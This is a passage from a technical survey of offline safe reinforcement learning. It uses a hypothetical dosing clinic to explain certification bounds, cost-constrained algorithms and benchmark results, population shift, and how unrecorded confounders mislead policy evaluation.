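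Poor coverage widens the bound. If the held-out records need importance weights, a single reaction can be multiplied by as much as the largest weight, and so the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is multiplied by that weight too. For 1,000 records and a largest weight of 2.5, the margin is 9.7 percentage points instead of 3.9. For the ten-day plan, with weights of up to 1,024, it is almost 4,000 points.

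The clinic has to keep the second part of the data out of the search. If it tested 100 unsafe policies on independent test sets, and each policy had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one passed. Testing repeatedly on one held-out set creates a similar problem, so a clinic that plans to test five candidates should allow only a 1% chance of error for each.

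An algorithm must be able to return no policy, because there may not be enough data for any algorithm to meet the requirement. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes falling back on the existing policy in that case. This fallback is only as safe as the existing policy. The paper also points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets the requirement, so designers should look for one that returns this less often.

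The 5% error rate also differs from the probability that a certified policy is unsafe, which can be much higher. Suppose clinics test 900 unsafe candidates, of which 5% pass, and 100 safe ones, of which 60% pass. Then 45 unsafe and 60 safe policies are certified, so 43% of the certificates are wrong. Haroon and Fleming found an extreme case when they repeated their certification procedure, described earlier, with many random samples of labels. On one task, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of the trials, and all of those certificates were wrong. The procedure still met its guarantee, which limits how often it issues a wrong certificate across all trials, including those that end without one.

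### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, applies the fallback to single actions instead of whole policies. If an action occurs in a state fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action in that state. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

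Suppose the old policy gave 70% of patients the standard dose, 25% the high dose and 5% an experimental dose with too few records. SPIBB keeps the experimental dose at 5% and, if it considers only benefit, gives the other 95% of patients the high dose. Both policies use the experimental dose equally often, so the average benefit rises by 0.14 however well that dose works. SPIBB can therefore guarantee with high probability that the new policy is not much worse than the old one.

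But the guarantee applies only to reward. In the example, the reaction rate rises by 4.2 percentage points, again regardless of the experimental dose's risk. A safe version would also have to compare costs with the baseline or test the result against an absolute limit. The Seldonian test can use an absolute limit directly, but it rejects an entire policy even if only a small part of it lacks data. SPIBB always returns a policy and can improve the well-recorded part, but it needs the old policy's probabilities, which an analyst may have to estimate.

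### Offline algorithms with a cost limit

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), one of two algorithms from 2022 that appear as baselines in most recent work, treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous by assigning them a high cost. It updates its reward estimates using only transitions it considers safe. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) object in *V-OCBF* that the artificial costs can distort the estimates. A network that learns to give unfamiliar actions a high cost may also raise the cost of similar actions that are well recorded and harmless.

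COptiDICE returns to the linear program over visits. Instead of the occupancy measure itself, it estimates the ratio

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^β(s, a),

which is the same ratio that defines coverage. The average of w times the reward over the records estimates the new policy's reward, and the average of w times the cost estimates its cost. The algorithm looks for the ratios that give the highest reward within the cost limit, then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions with these weights. An action that is missing from the records cannot receive any weight. In the clinic, the best weights are those of the coin-flip policy. With neural networks the ratios are hard to learn, and Yang and colleagues blame inaccurate ratios for COptiDICE's poor results in their tests.

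Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat five possible penalty weights for harm as the arms of a bandit. Their algorithm, O3SRL, trains the policy for a few steps with one weight and then adjusts the probability of choosing each weight. It does not need a separate off-policy evaluation, which can be unstable, in every round. Their proof covers an average of the policies from all rounds, but the version they tested keeps only the last policy. As with the clinic's alternating doses, the last policy can exceed the limit on harm even when the average is within it.

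Yang and colleagues' method, LexiSafe, alternates between reducing cost and increasing reward, with a penalty to keep the second step from undoing the first. Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, proposes 16 actions at each step, removes those it predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If it removes all 16, it takes the one with the lowest predicted danger. When close to danger, it also limits its proposals to more typical actions. On a simulated car task, this restriction reduced the cost from at least 1.36 times the limit to 0.80 times the limit.

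*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends tracking a remaining budget to cases where chance affects how much of the budget is used. Suppose a patient has a budget of 10 units of toxicity and today's dose uses 2, leaving 8. Half of such patients then need treatment that adds at least 3 more units, and the other half need at least 9. A budget of 8 would leave the second half with no allowed treatment. The paper's method, BCRL, instead gives each patient the minimum they need plus an equal share of the slack. The minimum averages 6, which is 2 below the remaining 8, so each patient gets 2 extra units and the new budgets are 5 and 11. The average total is still at most 10, but an unlucky patient may reach 13. This guarantee on the average assumes that the estimated minimums are correct.

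### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL) is a standard benchmark with 38 tasks in three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym for robots, and MetaDrive for driving. The records contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. A reward of 0 is that of the worst episode in the data, and 1 is that of the best. The cost is divided by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost.

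| New method and tasks | New method | CPQ | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL, 8 Bullet tasks | 0.51, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.83 | 0.55, 8.80 |
| FOCAL, 9 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 6.96 |
| FOCAL, 8 Bullet tasks | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.32, 5.28 | 0.55, 7.64 |
| FOCAL, 9 MetaDrive tasks | 0.35, 0.70 | −0.06, 0.24 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| LexiSafe, 5 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 0.79, 0.65 | −0.08, 1.14 | 0.51, 2.62 |
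| LexiSafe, 7 Bullet tasks | 0.61, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.78 | 0.53, 2.32 |

All three new methods kept their average cost within the limit on every task in the table. COptiDICE often earned as much reward but far exceeded the limit. CPQ was safe on the driving tasks only because it earned almost no reward. O3SRL met the limit on six of seven further tasks.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on all 38 tasks with three limits. Its average reward and cost were 0.38 and 0.57 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.58 and 0.67 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 0.69 and 0.81 in MetaDrive. They also trained policies on records of ships in the Singapore Strait. The policy with the fewest close encounters never completed the task. BCRL's policy succeeded 88% of the time and had a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships.

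Some policies can break the cost limit even when the average over training runs is below it. O3SRL had an average cost of 0.68 on DroneRun over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs cannot be negative, one policy must have had about twice the permitted cost and the other two almost none. FOCAL had an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 on CarGoal2, so at least one of its three policies also broke the limit. A developer who trains only one policy from a fixed record could get an unsafe one.

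Results for the same baseline also vary between papers. On CarRun, with the same limit of 5, Chemingui and colleagues report a cost of 0.20 for CPQ, while Keswani and colleagues report 10.49. This large difference suggests that training details matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Removing unsafe examples does not solve the problem either. Haroon and Fleming's earlier results showed that even policies that imitated only safe trajectories sometimes broke the cost limit. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the trajectories their own method selected were unsafe, but the resulting policy had a cost of 59 against a limit of 20. Selection did help a stronger learner, the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a target reward and cost. Without selection, it broke the limit on eight navigation tasks at every cost target they tried. When they retrained it on certified selections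 from four tasks, two of them navigation tasks, all 36 runs stayed within the limit.

Unsafe examples can be useful because they show the learner where the danger is. Tayal and colleagues warn that existing methods often struggle when the data contain few or no unsafe transitions. When Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, it stayed within the cost limit on the tasks they tested but generally earned less reward. Those trajectories still included some violations, so the test does not show what would happen if the data contained none.

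### Settings chosen with a simulator

The final tests all use a simulator, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a hospital with only records could not choose an algorithm's settings that way or pick the safest of RCI's 15 policies. Chemingui and colleagues chose to use five prices after comparing simulated results from using two, five and ten prices. They also compared maximum prices of 2, 5 and 10. On DroneCircle, a maximum of 2 led to a cost 13 times the limit, while the maximum they chose, 5, led to 0.23 times the limit. These comparisons used the same tasks as the main results, so online testing informed at least some of the settings.

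Yang and colleagues tuned LexiSafe by hand and do not describe an offline test for choosing among settings. Keswani and colleagues used the same settings for every task but do not explain how they chose them. The benchmark results therefore show what these methods can achieve with suitable settings, but not whether a developer could find those settings from the records alone.

### When the population changes

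A certificate applies to the population that the test data represent. Suppose a candidate policy causes severe reactions in 2% of robust patients and 12% of frail ones. In 10,000 held-out cases, 10% of the patients are frail, so the overall rate is 3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 4.2%, so the policy passes a 5% limit. The clinic then starts accepting referrals from a hospital for the elderly.

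| Share of frail patients | Reaction rate |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test data | 3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 6% |

If 40% of the new patients are frail, the policy breaks the limit, even though the risk for each kind of patient has not changed and the test was done correctly. More data from the old population would not help, because the interval would only narrow around 3%.

If the clinic knows the new shares in advance, it can reweight the test data. Robust patients get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and frail patients a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The estimate rises to the correct 6%, but the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 5,000. If the clinic does not know the shares, it can require the policy to meet the limit in each group. This policy would fail for frail patients, so the clinic would have to give them a different treatment.

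Both remedies assume that the risk within each group stays the same. They also require the records to show which patients are frail. If doctors noticed frailty but did not write it down, the clinic could neither reweight the cases nor test the groups separately.

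## Confounding by causes the data do not record

A clinic can draw the wrong conclusions from its records even if its patients stay the same. If doctors avoid giving the high dose to patients who look frail but don't record frailty, then frailty is a hidden confounder, because it affects both the choice of dose and the outcome.

### Seeing a dose and setting it

Suppose half of the clinic's patients are frail.

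| Patients | Reactions on high dose | Reactions on standard dose | Share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 15% | 3% | 10% |
| Robust | 1% | 1% | 90% |

If everyone got the high dose, 8% would have a severe reaction (the average of 15% and 1%), compared with 2% if everyone got the standard dose. These are the true rates from the start of the example. The rates in the records of 10,000 patients are very different.

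| Dose | Frail patients | Robust patients | Reactions | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 4,500 | 75 + 45 = 120 | 2.4% | 8% |
| Standard | 4,500 | 500 | 135 + 5 = 140 | 2.8% | 2% |

The high dose appears well within the 5% limit and the safer of the two doses. A learner that maximised benefit within the limit would therefore give it to everyone. Reactions would rise from 260 to 800 per 10,000 patients, 750 of them in frail patients.

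Causal notation separates the two kinds of rate. P(Y | A) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where someone happened to take action A. P(Y | do(A)) is its probability if a policy sets the action to A for everyone. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these "seeing" and "doing". With a hidden cause U, they are

P(Y | A = a) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, u) P(u | a)

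P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, u) P(u).

Both formulas average the same reaction rates, but with different weights. Only 10% of the patients who got the high dose were frail, so P(Y | A) is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.4%. Half of all patients are frail, so P(Y | do(A)) is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1% = 8%. Confounding is the difference between these two probabilities, and it arises because frailty (u) influenced the choice of dose (a). It would disappear if doctors ignored frailty or if frailty had no effect on reactions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) makes the same distinction for each recorded context x, so knowing a patient's age, for example, does not remove the problem if frailty still varies among patients of that age.

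If the records included frailty, the clinic could calculate a rate for each group and average the two correctly. Most off-policy evaluation assumes that the records contain every such cause. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call this assumption sequential ignorability and say it almost always fails when the old policy is unknown. Clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, and little of that reaches the electronic record. Privacy rules can also create a confounder by removing a variable that doctors used, such as a patient's socioeconomic status.

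### Why more records do not help

With 5,000 high doses, the two-standard-error interval for the reaction rate runs from 2.0% to 2.8%. With 500,000, it would narrow to between 2.36% and 2.44% but would still be centered on the wrong rate.

More data can make the outcome worse. Suppose the clinic applies the Seldonian test described earlier to a policy of giving everyone the high dose. With 12 reactions among 500 held-out high doses, the upper bound is 7.9%, and the test correctly returns no policy. With 120 reactions among 5,000, the bound is 4.1%, and the test certifies a policy whose true rate is 8%. Pessimism fails for the same reason. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) point out in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* that it usually guards against statistical uncertainty, which does not measure how strongly a hidden cause influenced past decisions.

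Several other problems can make past data misleading, and they need different remedies.

| Problem | How it could arise in the clinic | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Only ten patients had the high dose, and by luck none reacted | More records of the same kind |
| Poor coverage | Doctors never gave the high dose to patients over 80 | Records of such patients on the high dose |
| Selective labels | The clinic follows up only patients on the high dose | Following up the other patients |
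| Population shift | More of the new patients are frail | Data from the new population, or correct reweighting |
| Confounding | Doctors avoid the high dose in frail patients and do not record frailty | Recording frailty, or choosing doses without regard to it |

Confounding is the only problem in the table for the confounded clinic. Every patient has a recorded outcome, the population has not changed, and each dose has 5,000 records. The all-high policy has an ample effective sample size of 5,000. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) also treats hidden confounding and action coverage as separate issues, and notes that conservative Q-learning, a well-known pessimistic method, cannot handle the confounding.

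The difference between confounding and noise is clearest in a linear model. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the data contain all the relevant features, least squares converges to the true weights despite noise in the outcomes. When a feature is missing, its effect biases the estimated weights of the others by an amount that depends on the old policy. Suppose the reaction rate on the high dose is 1%, plus 14 percentage points if the patient is frail, and the data do not record frailty. If a tenth of the patients on the high dose were frail, the estimated rate converges to 1% + 0.1 × 14%, or 2.4%. To correct this estimate, the clinic would need to know the share of those patients who were frail, which is not in the data.

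No algorithm can identify the all-high policy's reaction rate from these records alone. Suppose a second clinic had no hidden cause, its doctors tossed a fair coin, and the true reaction rates were 2.4% and 2.8%. Its records would look exactly like the first clinic's. But the all-high policy would be safe in one clinic and unsafe in the other, so any method that uses only the records must be wrong about at least one of them.

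Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove a sequential version in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*. They construct two decision problems that produce identical data, but the value of the same new policy differs between them by 2εH, where H is the number of steps and ε measures how strongly the hidden cause influenced the old policy. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.49, the gap is 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

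Limits on tail risk are no safer from confounding than limits on averages. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Shen, Dunn and Zavlanos, 2022) considers a learner that copies whichever action has the best CVaR in an expert's records. If the expert used information that the records omit, that action can be the worst one available.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well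 that fewer of them died than in the general population.

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 30% die without it. If 95% of them get it, about 6% die, well below the 10.9% death rate among all 14,199 patients in the dataset. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of this low figure, their risk of death would be 30%.

The dataset described each patient by 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and lab results, but none recorded intensive care. Unlike in the clinic's case, the missing variable was therefore the treatment itself, not a common cause of treatment and outcome. The mistake is similar, though, because the model estimated the risk under the care that doctors had chosen, while the hospital needed to know the risk under the care it would choose. Recording the treatment might not have been enough. If doctors sent home only the mildest asthma cases,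 severity would have confounded a comparison of home and intensive care.

Whether the model is correct therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Testing accuracy on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care. On one dataset, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, scoring 0.86 against 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The project still rejected the networks for use on patients because, although it could have corrected the asthma error, nobody could tell what similar errors they contained. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but one could correct it by changing the weight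 on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still inspect. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the reason is again that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care. But inspection helps only when an expert recognises a pattern as implausible, and few people would have questioned the clinic's 2.4% and 2.8%.

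### Hidden causes that last

A hidden cause that persists from day to day also breaks the Markov assumption, because a patient's history contains information about it that the recorded state lacks. Suppose a coin flip decides each morning's dose, so there is no confounding, and two patients both get the high dose on Monday. One has a reaction and recovers, and the other has no reaction. On Tuesday morning their recorded conditions are identical. But the patient who reacted has a 94% chance of being frail and a 14% risk from another high dose, compared with a 7.5% risk for the other patient.

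An analyst might estimate the risk of a ten-day plan by calculating one daily reaction rate for each dose and assuming that it applies independently every day. Alternatively, the analyst might estimate each day's risk only from patients with the same doses and reactions so far. With unlimited data, and if treatment continues after a reaction, the two methods give the following estimated chances of at least one reaction.

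| Plan | Who chose the past doses | Single daily rate | Full recorded history | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high doses | Coin | 57% | 45% | 45% |
| Ten standard doses | Coin | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Ten high doses | Doctors | 22% | 11% | 45% |
| Ten standard doses | Doctors | 25% | 26% | 18% |

When a coin flip chose the doses, the single rate overestimates the danger of the high dose because reactions cluster in the same frail patients. Fitted Q-evaluation is a standard method of estimating a policy's value, and Kausik and colleagues prove that its error of this kind can be arbitrarily large, even with infinite data and an old policy that ignored the hidden cause. Using the full history solves the problem in this case.

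Using the full history makes the high-dose estimate worse when doctors chose the doses. If a doctor decides afresh each morning with the probabilities above, a robust patient gets ten high doses in a row about 3.5 billion times as often as a frail one, so the records of that plan describe almost only robust patients. Even a weak preference has a large effect after many decisions. If doctors gave the high dose to 55% of robust and 45% of frail patients each day, frail patients would make up 45% of those with one high dose but only 12% of those with ten. Namkoong and colleagues warn that small amounts of confounding at every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

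Bruns-Smith and Zhou call a hidden cause memoryless if, given the present recorded state, it does not depend on the past. A patient's passing discomfort might be memoryless, but frailty is memoryless only if the recorded state includes good substitutes for it, such as recent measures of how well the patient functions. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the recorded states and actions are Markov exactly when the hidden causes are memoryless. An analyst can therefore test for hidden causes that are not memoryless by checking whether older history helps to predict the next state or action.

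But passing this test does not rule out confounding. If each patient's frailty came and went at random every morning, the records would pass and the estimate for ten high doses would still be 22%, but the truth would now be 57%. Models of the environment have the same weakness. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, note that when the data omit a context that influenced past actions, the transitions and rewards a model learns differ from those a new policy would face. A clinic that tested its policy in a simulator built from its own records would repeat the error.

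In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) demonstrate this problem with the video game Pong. They recorded a skilled agent playing, then hid the opponent's side of the screen from the learner. The skilled agent tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they were. Two standard learners trained on these recordings, one with a memory, failed to find an effective policy and did worse than a learner that trained by playing the masked game, without the recordings.

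### A casino that exploits its players' habits

Randomising actions removes confounding, but it can also discard useful information. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines. A player's choice of machine depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and the four combinations are equally likely. Players do not know that these conditions affect their choice, but the casino does and sets the chances of winning accordingly.

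| Situation | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Player's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights steady | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, the average of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and inspectors check this by assigning players to machines at random. Under random assignment each machine pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes the inspection.

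A player who always went against their inclination would win 45% of the time, the average of the four remaining entries. The inclination is informative because it depends on the same hidden causes as the payout. A player drawn to machine 1 is either sober and facing steady lights or drunk and facing blinking ones, and machine 2 is better in both cases. In this example, a player who could see the hidden causes directly would not do better than 45%.

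An ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores inclination estimates that both machines pay out 30% of the time, so it has no basis for choosing between them. It wins 15 percentage points less often than a player who knows the situation, so its regret over 1,000 rounds was 150. Using the inclination as context reduced regret to 11. A third version also started with the records of natural play, which already give the payout rate for following one's inclination, and its regret was about 1.

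In a second set of payouts, machine 1 won more often in the records (40% to 15%), but machine 2 won more often under random assignment (37.5% to 35%). Going against one's inclination won 45% of the time, which was again better than always playing either machine.

### What randomisation fixes and what it leaves unused

If the clinic chooses doses by coin flip, frailty cannot influence the choice, and P(Y | A) equals P(Y | do(A)). About half of the patients on each dose are then frail, and the observed rates approach 8% and 2%. The choice need not be purely random, as long as it depends only on information the learner records. The bandit algorithms described earlier meet this condition because they choose the actions themselves, but they can lose this protection if people overrule them. If doctors refused the high dose for half of the frail patients assigned to it and the clinic analysed only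 the doses actually given, the observed rate for the high dose would fall from 8% to 5.7%.

The clinic could also ask doctors which dose they would choose before the coin decides, and record the answer.

| Doctor's preferred dose | Reactions on high dose | Reactions on standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Standard | 13.6% | 2.8% |

A trial that ignored these preferences would yield only the column averages, 8% and 2%. The best policy based on those averages is still to flip a fair coin, which gives a reaction rate of 5%. Following the doctors' preferences gives as many patients the high dose but lowers the reaction rate to 2.6%. Inclination is therefore useful in both the clinic and the casino, but worth following only in the clinic.

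If the limit applies only to the average, the clinic could also give the high dose to 44% of the patients for whom doctors prefer the standard one. Then 72% of all patients would get the high dose, and the overall reaction rate would be 5%. However, the additional patients would each face a 13.6% risk, which a per-patient limit would forbid.

Combining randomised data with old records also requires care. A sample of 400 randomised high doses with 32 severe reactions is enough by itself to show that the dose breaks the limit. If the clinic pooled these with the 5,000 confounded high doses in its old records, the estimated rate would be 2.8%. The combined estimate would not reach 5% until the clinic had given about 4,300 randomised high doses and seen nearly 350 severe reactions.

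## Learning policies from confounded data

The clinic's records are consistent with the high dose causing reactions in 2.4% of patients or in 8%. They still limit the possible rates to a range, which an added assumption or another kind of data can narrow.

### Worst-case bounds

Of the clinic's 10,000 patients, 5,000 got the high dose and 120 of those had a severe reaction. The same 120 would react if everyone got the high dose. Of the other 5,000, anywhere from none to all might react. The rate under an all-high policy therefore lies between

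120 / 10,000 = 1.2%  and  (120 + 5,000) / 10,000 = 51.2%.

For the standard dose, the range is 1.4% to 51.4%. The true rates, 8% and 2%, are inside these ranges, but so are many others. Shen and colleagues give the general form for an action x and an outcome y, where y′ stands for every other outcome:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′).

The width of the range equals the share of patients who did not get the action, so more records of the same kind do not narrow it. To show that a dose with a recorded rate of 2.4% meets the 5% limit, the clinic would need records in which doctors gave that dose to at least 97.3% of patients.

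The bounds still allow a small change. Under existing practice, 2.6% of patients have reactions, and confounding does not distort this figure because it comes directly from the records. If the clinic picked 4.9% of patients at random for the high dose and let doctors decide for the rest, the overall reaction rate could not exceed 5%.

### Limiting the influence of the hidden cause

The marginal sensitivity model narrows the range by assuming that the hidden cause has only a limited effect on the choice of treatment. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, trace it to a 2006 paper by Tan. Let e(a, x) be the probability that a patient with recorded features x got treatment a, and e(a, x, u) the probability for such a patient with hidden cause u. The model requires

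1/Λ ≤ [ e(a, x) / (1 − e(a, x)) ] · [ (1 − e(a, x, u)) / e(a, x, u) ] ≤ Λ.

The hidden cause can thus change the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no confounding. In the clinic, half of all patients got the high dose, so the overall odds were 1. The odds were 1/9 for frail patients and 9 for robust ones, so the true Λ is 9, although the records do not show this.

If the clinic knew each patient's true probability of getting the high dose, it could correct the rate by weighting each high-dose patient by the inverse of that probability. Odds between 1/Λ and Λ give weights between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. The weights must also average 2, because 5,000 patients have to represent 10,000. The highest possible reaction rate comes from giving the largest weight to all 120 patients who reacted:

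120 (1 + Λ) / 10,000 = 0.012 (1 + Λ).

The other 4,880 patients can have smaller weights to keep the average at 2. This is possible up to a Λ of about 40, after which the bound rises more slowly towards 51.2%.

| Λ | Rate if everyone got the high dose | Rate if everyone got the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% to 3.6% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% to 4.8% | 1.9% to 5.6% |
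| 9 | 1.3% to 12% | 1.6% to 14% |
| No limit | 1.2% to 51.2% | 1.4% to 51.4% |

The upper bound for the high dose rises above the 5% limit at a Λ of about 3.2. A clinic that assumed a Λ of 3 would give everyone the high dose, and 8% of its patients would have a reaction. At the true Λ of 9, the bound is 12%, which is higher than the true rate of 8% because it is calculated as if all 120 patients who had a reaction were frail, when 45 were robust. The clinic could not certify the standard dose at this Λ either, although that dose is safe.

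The conclusions therefore depend on Λ, but the records fit a Λ of 1 as well as a Λ of 9. Hess and colleagues suggest choosing it from knowledge of the field or with heuristics based on the data. A common heuristic is to leave out a recorded variable, such as age, and measure how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment. But even if age changes the odds by a factor of 2, an unrecorded variable such as frailty could change them by a factor of 9.

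### Improving on a baseline

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use this model to choose a policy. Their method compares each candidate with a baseline, such as the current standard of care, and selects the one with the largest worst-case improvement. They prove that the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline if there is enough data and the assumed limit on confounding is correct.

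A comparison can be much more fragile than an absolute limit. Suppose the clinic cares only about reactions and its baseline is the standard dose for everyone. The recorded rates, 2.4% and 2.8%, favour the high dose. In the worst case, the high dose is still no more harmful only if

0.012 (1 + Λ) ≤ 0.014 (1 + 1/Λ),

which requires a Λ of at most 14/12, or 1.17. If the clinic allows for any more confounding than that, the method will keep the standard dose.

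Kallus and Zhou's main example is the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the therapy raised the incidence of the disease so much that the investigators stopped that arm early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. Kallus and Zhou used these data to build a partly simulated test, in which they learned policies from the observational records and evaluated them on the trial. Policies that ignored confounding did harm, while the policies learned with their method could improve on the baseline for a variety of simulated treatment effects.

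Hess and colleagues criticise the earlier method because its bounds are not sharp, meaning that a tighter bound would also be valid. The requirement that the weights average 2 shows how much this can matter. If an analyst let each weight vary separately and then divided by their total, the upper bound for the high dose at a Λ of 9 would be 18% instead of 12%. Hess and colleagues derive sharp bounds for each treatment and context, then average them:

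V⁺(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Q⁺(a, X) ].

Q⁺(a, X) is the worst average outcome that treatment a could have for patients with features X, where higher values are worse. It has an explicit formula, so the learner no longer needs an inner search for the worst weights, a step that can be unstable. The estimator also has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased one, and it beat existing methods on synthetic and real data. A sharper bound makes the policy less overcautious, but it gives no protection if Λ is too small.

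### Confounding over many decisions

Over a sequence of decisions, the errors in the weights multiply. Suppose doctors gave the high dose to half of the patients each day, and 1% of those who got it ten days in a row had a reaction. With a Λ of 1.5, a patient's true weight for one day can be 2.5 instead of 2, or 1.25 times as large. Over ten days the factor is 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, so the true reaction rate for the plan could be as high as 9.3%. If the hidden cause influenced only one of the ten decisions, the true rate could be at most 1.25%.

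Namkoong and colleagues therefore limit their model to confounding at a single decision and bound a policy's total reward under that assumption. The assumption might hold in a hospital where a doctor makes one unrecorded judgement on admission and then follows a written protocol, but it would not hold in the clinic, where doctors can see every morning that a patient is frail.

### Instruments

Another way to deal with confounding is to find something that changed the treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient. Suppose the clinic's ordering software suggests the high dose in some weeks, which it picks at random. The suggestion can serve as an instrument. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits*, list three conditions:

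- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment.
- Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Unconfoundedness: it is independent of the hidden cause.

Suppose the suggestion raises the share of frail patients on the high dose from 10% to 20%, and of robust patients from 90% to 100%. The overall share on the high dose rises by 10 percentage points, and the reaction rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. Dividing 0.6 by 0.1 gives 6 percentage points, the true difference in reaction rate between the doses, and the calculation requires no record of frailty.

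If doctors followed the suggestion only for robust patients, the reaction rate would not change, and the clinic would wrongly estimate that the high dose adds no risk. An instrument identifies the effect only for patients whose treatment it changes, and they may differ from other patients.

Exclusion can also fail. If the clinic had an extra nurse in the weeks with the suggestion, and the nurse lowered the reaction rate by 0.3 points, the estimate would fall from 6 points to 3. A weak instrument makes the error much larger. If the suggestion changed the dose for only 1% of patients, the same nurse effect would make the estimate −24 points.

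Gong and Zhang use instruments in a bandit problem where a hidden cause affects both the context and the reward. One of their examples is air travel, where a conference that the airline doesn't know about raises both ticket prices and sales. The cost of fuel can serve as an instrument because it affects sales only through the price. Their model is

y = f(x) + e,

where x is the context and action together, f is the function to learn, and e contains the hidden cause. Because e is independent of the instrument z, it has the same average for every value of z, so the average of y given z depends only on f. The algorithm re-estimates f at the start of each epoch, using only data from the previous one, and then tries actions with higher estimated rewards more often. Its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms. In simulations with 1,024 rounds, a strong instrument flattened the growth of regret,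 but regret grew almost in proportion to T when the instrument contributed only 1% of the context.

The model assumes that the hidden cause adds the same amount to the outcome whichever action the learner takes. Frailty violates this assumption because it adds 2 percentage points to the risk on the standard dose and 14 on the high dose. An instrument may also be hard to find in old records, since most things that influence a doctor's choice are related to the patient's condition.

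### Proxies

Records sometimes include a proxy for the hidden cause. Suppose the clinic records walking speed, and 80% of its frail patients walk slowly, compared with 20% of robust ones. If it calculates the high dose's reaction rate separately for slow and other patients and averages the two, it gets 3.3%. This is closer to the true 8% than the raw 2.4% is, but still within the limit. Adjusting for walking speed removes only part of the confounding because walking speed is an imperfect measure of frailty.

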